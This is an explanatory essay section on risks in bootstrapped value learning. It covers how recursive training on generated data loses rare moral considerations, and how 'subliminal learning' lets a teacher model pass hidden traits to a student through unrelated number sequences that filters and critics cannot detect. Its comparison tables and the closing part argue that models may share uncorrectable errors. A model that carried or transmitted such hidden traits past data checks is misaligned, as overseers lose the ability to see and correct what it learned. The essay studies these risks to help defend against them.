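Chance alone can cause the first stage. Suppose a duty makes up 0.1% of the considerations a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions the duty. If each model reproduces the frequencies it was trained on, the chance that the duty has vanished is about 84% after ten rounds. Once lost, the duty can't come back unless someone adds it from outside. With 10,000 considerations per round, the chance of losing it in the first round is only about 0.005%. Large samples slow this loss, but they don't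 help if a filter or a low temperature systematically removes rare answers.

Total counts may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image models on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and generated ones, some with added random noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of highly typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had blurred the actual bags and caused the classifier to label other items as bags.

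Something similar could happen to moral considerations, although the experiment did not involve language. A model might mention family duties as often as before but replace the specific duty to consult one's grandparents with vague ones such as "family harmony", so counting the mentions would not reveal the loss.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that keeping enough real data in each round can prevent or reduce collapse, which it calls inevitable when models train only on generated data. *A Dominant Supplier* says that accumulating data over the generations, instead of replacing it, also avoids collapse. For value learning, this would mean keeping the original human judgments in the training data in every round.

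Reused random seeds may also explain some of the most dramatic results. *Break Step* (2026) found that models in its experiments rapidly lost varied wording because every generation used the same seeds, which repeated the same accidents of sampling. All seven models that lost variety with reused seeds kept it with independent ones. Finite samples could still cause slower losses.

Rao and colleagues' students produced more varied contexts as the rounds went on. Of ten sampled contexts, an average of 4.78 were both valid and distinct for the first student, and 5.69 for the final one. Their training used new human-written acts in each round and a filter against repetition. Without that filter, the third student averaged 4.73 instead of 5.21. A few well-designed rounds therefore don't have to narrow a model's range, but this is little evidence of what dozens would do.

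Using several models instead of one protects only partly. *A Dominant Supplier* also cites work in which models trained on one another's outputs became more alike, which would make them less useful as checks on one another.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pass on traits that no reader could find in its output. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers delete anything that isn't a number and train a student on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

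The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it was a fragile product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

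Later work partly contradicts them. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size and trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats. A student that trained all its parameters named the cat 3% of the time, while one with the smallest adapter did so 87% of the time. Using more distinct sequences strengthened the effect, and so did penalties that keep a student close to its original parameters, which one might have expected to protect it.

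The effect is much stronger if teacher and student start from the same model. The original explanation was that when they start with the same parameters, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, even if the outputs are about something else. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly suggests that the student picks up the trait through features specific to one model.

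In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with families of small models that differ in known ways. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every control student. The last column gives the median rise among those students, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above all controls | Median rise |
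|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually weak without one. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in a student whose parameters were all trained, so adapters aren't necessary either.

Kaleido's student and teacher came from different companies, so this channel was probably unimportant there. It is a greater risk in bootstrapped value learning, where each version of a model typically learns from an earlier version or a closely related model. A critic that checks the training data for bad moral judgments can't detect a preference that the teacher passes on through the numbers it tends to choose.

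Testing a student only for its teacher's known biases may miss other biases it has picked up. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers favourites such as colours, animals and cities, and found that in 75% of cases some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. If values transfer in the same way, a teacher that puts too much weight on obedience might produce a student that puts too much weight on tradition. These studies mostly use harmless preferences, so it is uncertain whether moral values transfer as easily.

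### Can models correct errors they share?

The optimistic case is that a model may know far more about human values than its labels show. A label records only what someone thought about one situation, while pretraining text also contains people's arguments, regrets, excuses and changes of mind. The success of strong students with weak supervisors supports this case, and so does the improvement in Claude's behaviour after it rewrote its own answers. If the optimists are right, the early rounds of bootstrapping only need to get a model to use the moral knowledge it already has.

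That argument is strongest where people broadly agree and the model errs in applying what they agree on. It is weaker where the pretraining text itself is biased, as in the earlier example of the duty to consult one's grandparents. The model's critique will then have the same bias as its answer, and each round can make the model more certain.

Asking several models doesn't solve this. Suppose three judges rate the relevance of the duty to consult one's grandparents at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their average is correct if the right answer is 0.2, but all three are badly wrong if it is 0.8. The judges disagree by the same amounts in either case, so their disagreement can't show which answer is right.

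Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for linear models. In one of their examples, two possible truths fit the same supervisors' labels, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. Under one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 units lower than that supervisor's, and under the other its error is 1 unit higher.

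The result on human labels is more encouraging. Deciding how much to trust each of m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. In this simplified setting, a modest number of reliable labels can correct the weights given to many model judgments, so bootstrapping could still save most of the human work.

The reliable labels have to cover the questions on which the models might all be wrong, and they have to come from people who don't share the error. For the duty to grandparents, a few dozen judgments from families that take it seriously would be more useful than thousands from the crowd whose opinions the models already reproduce.
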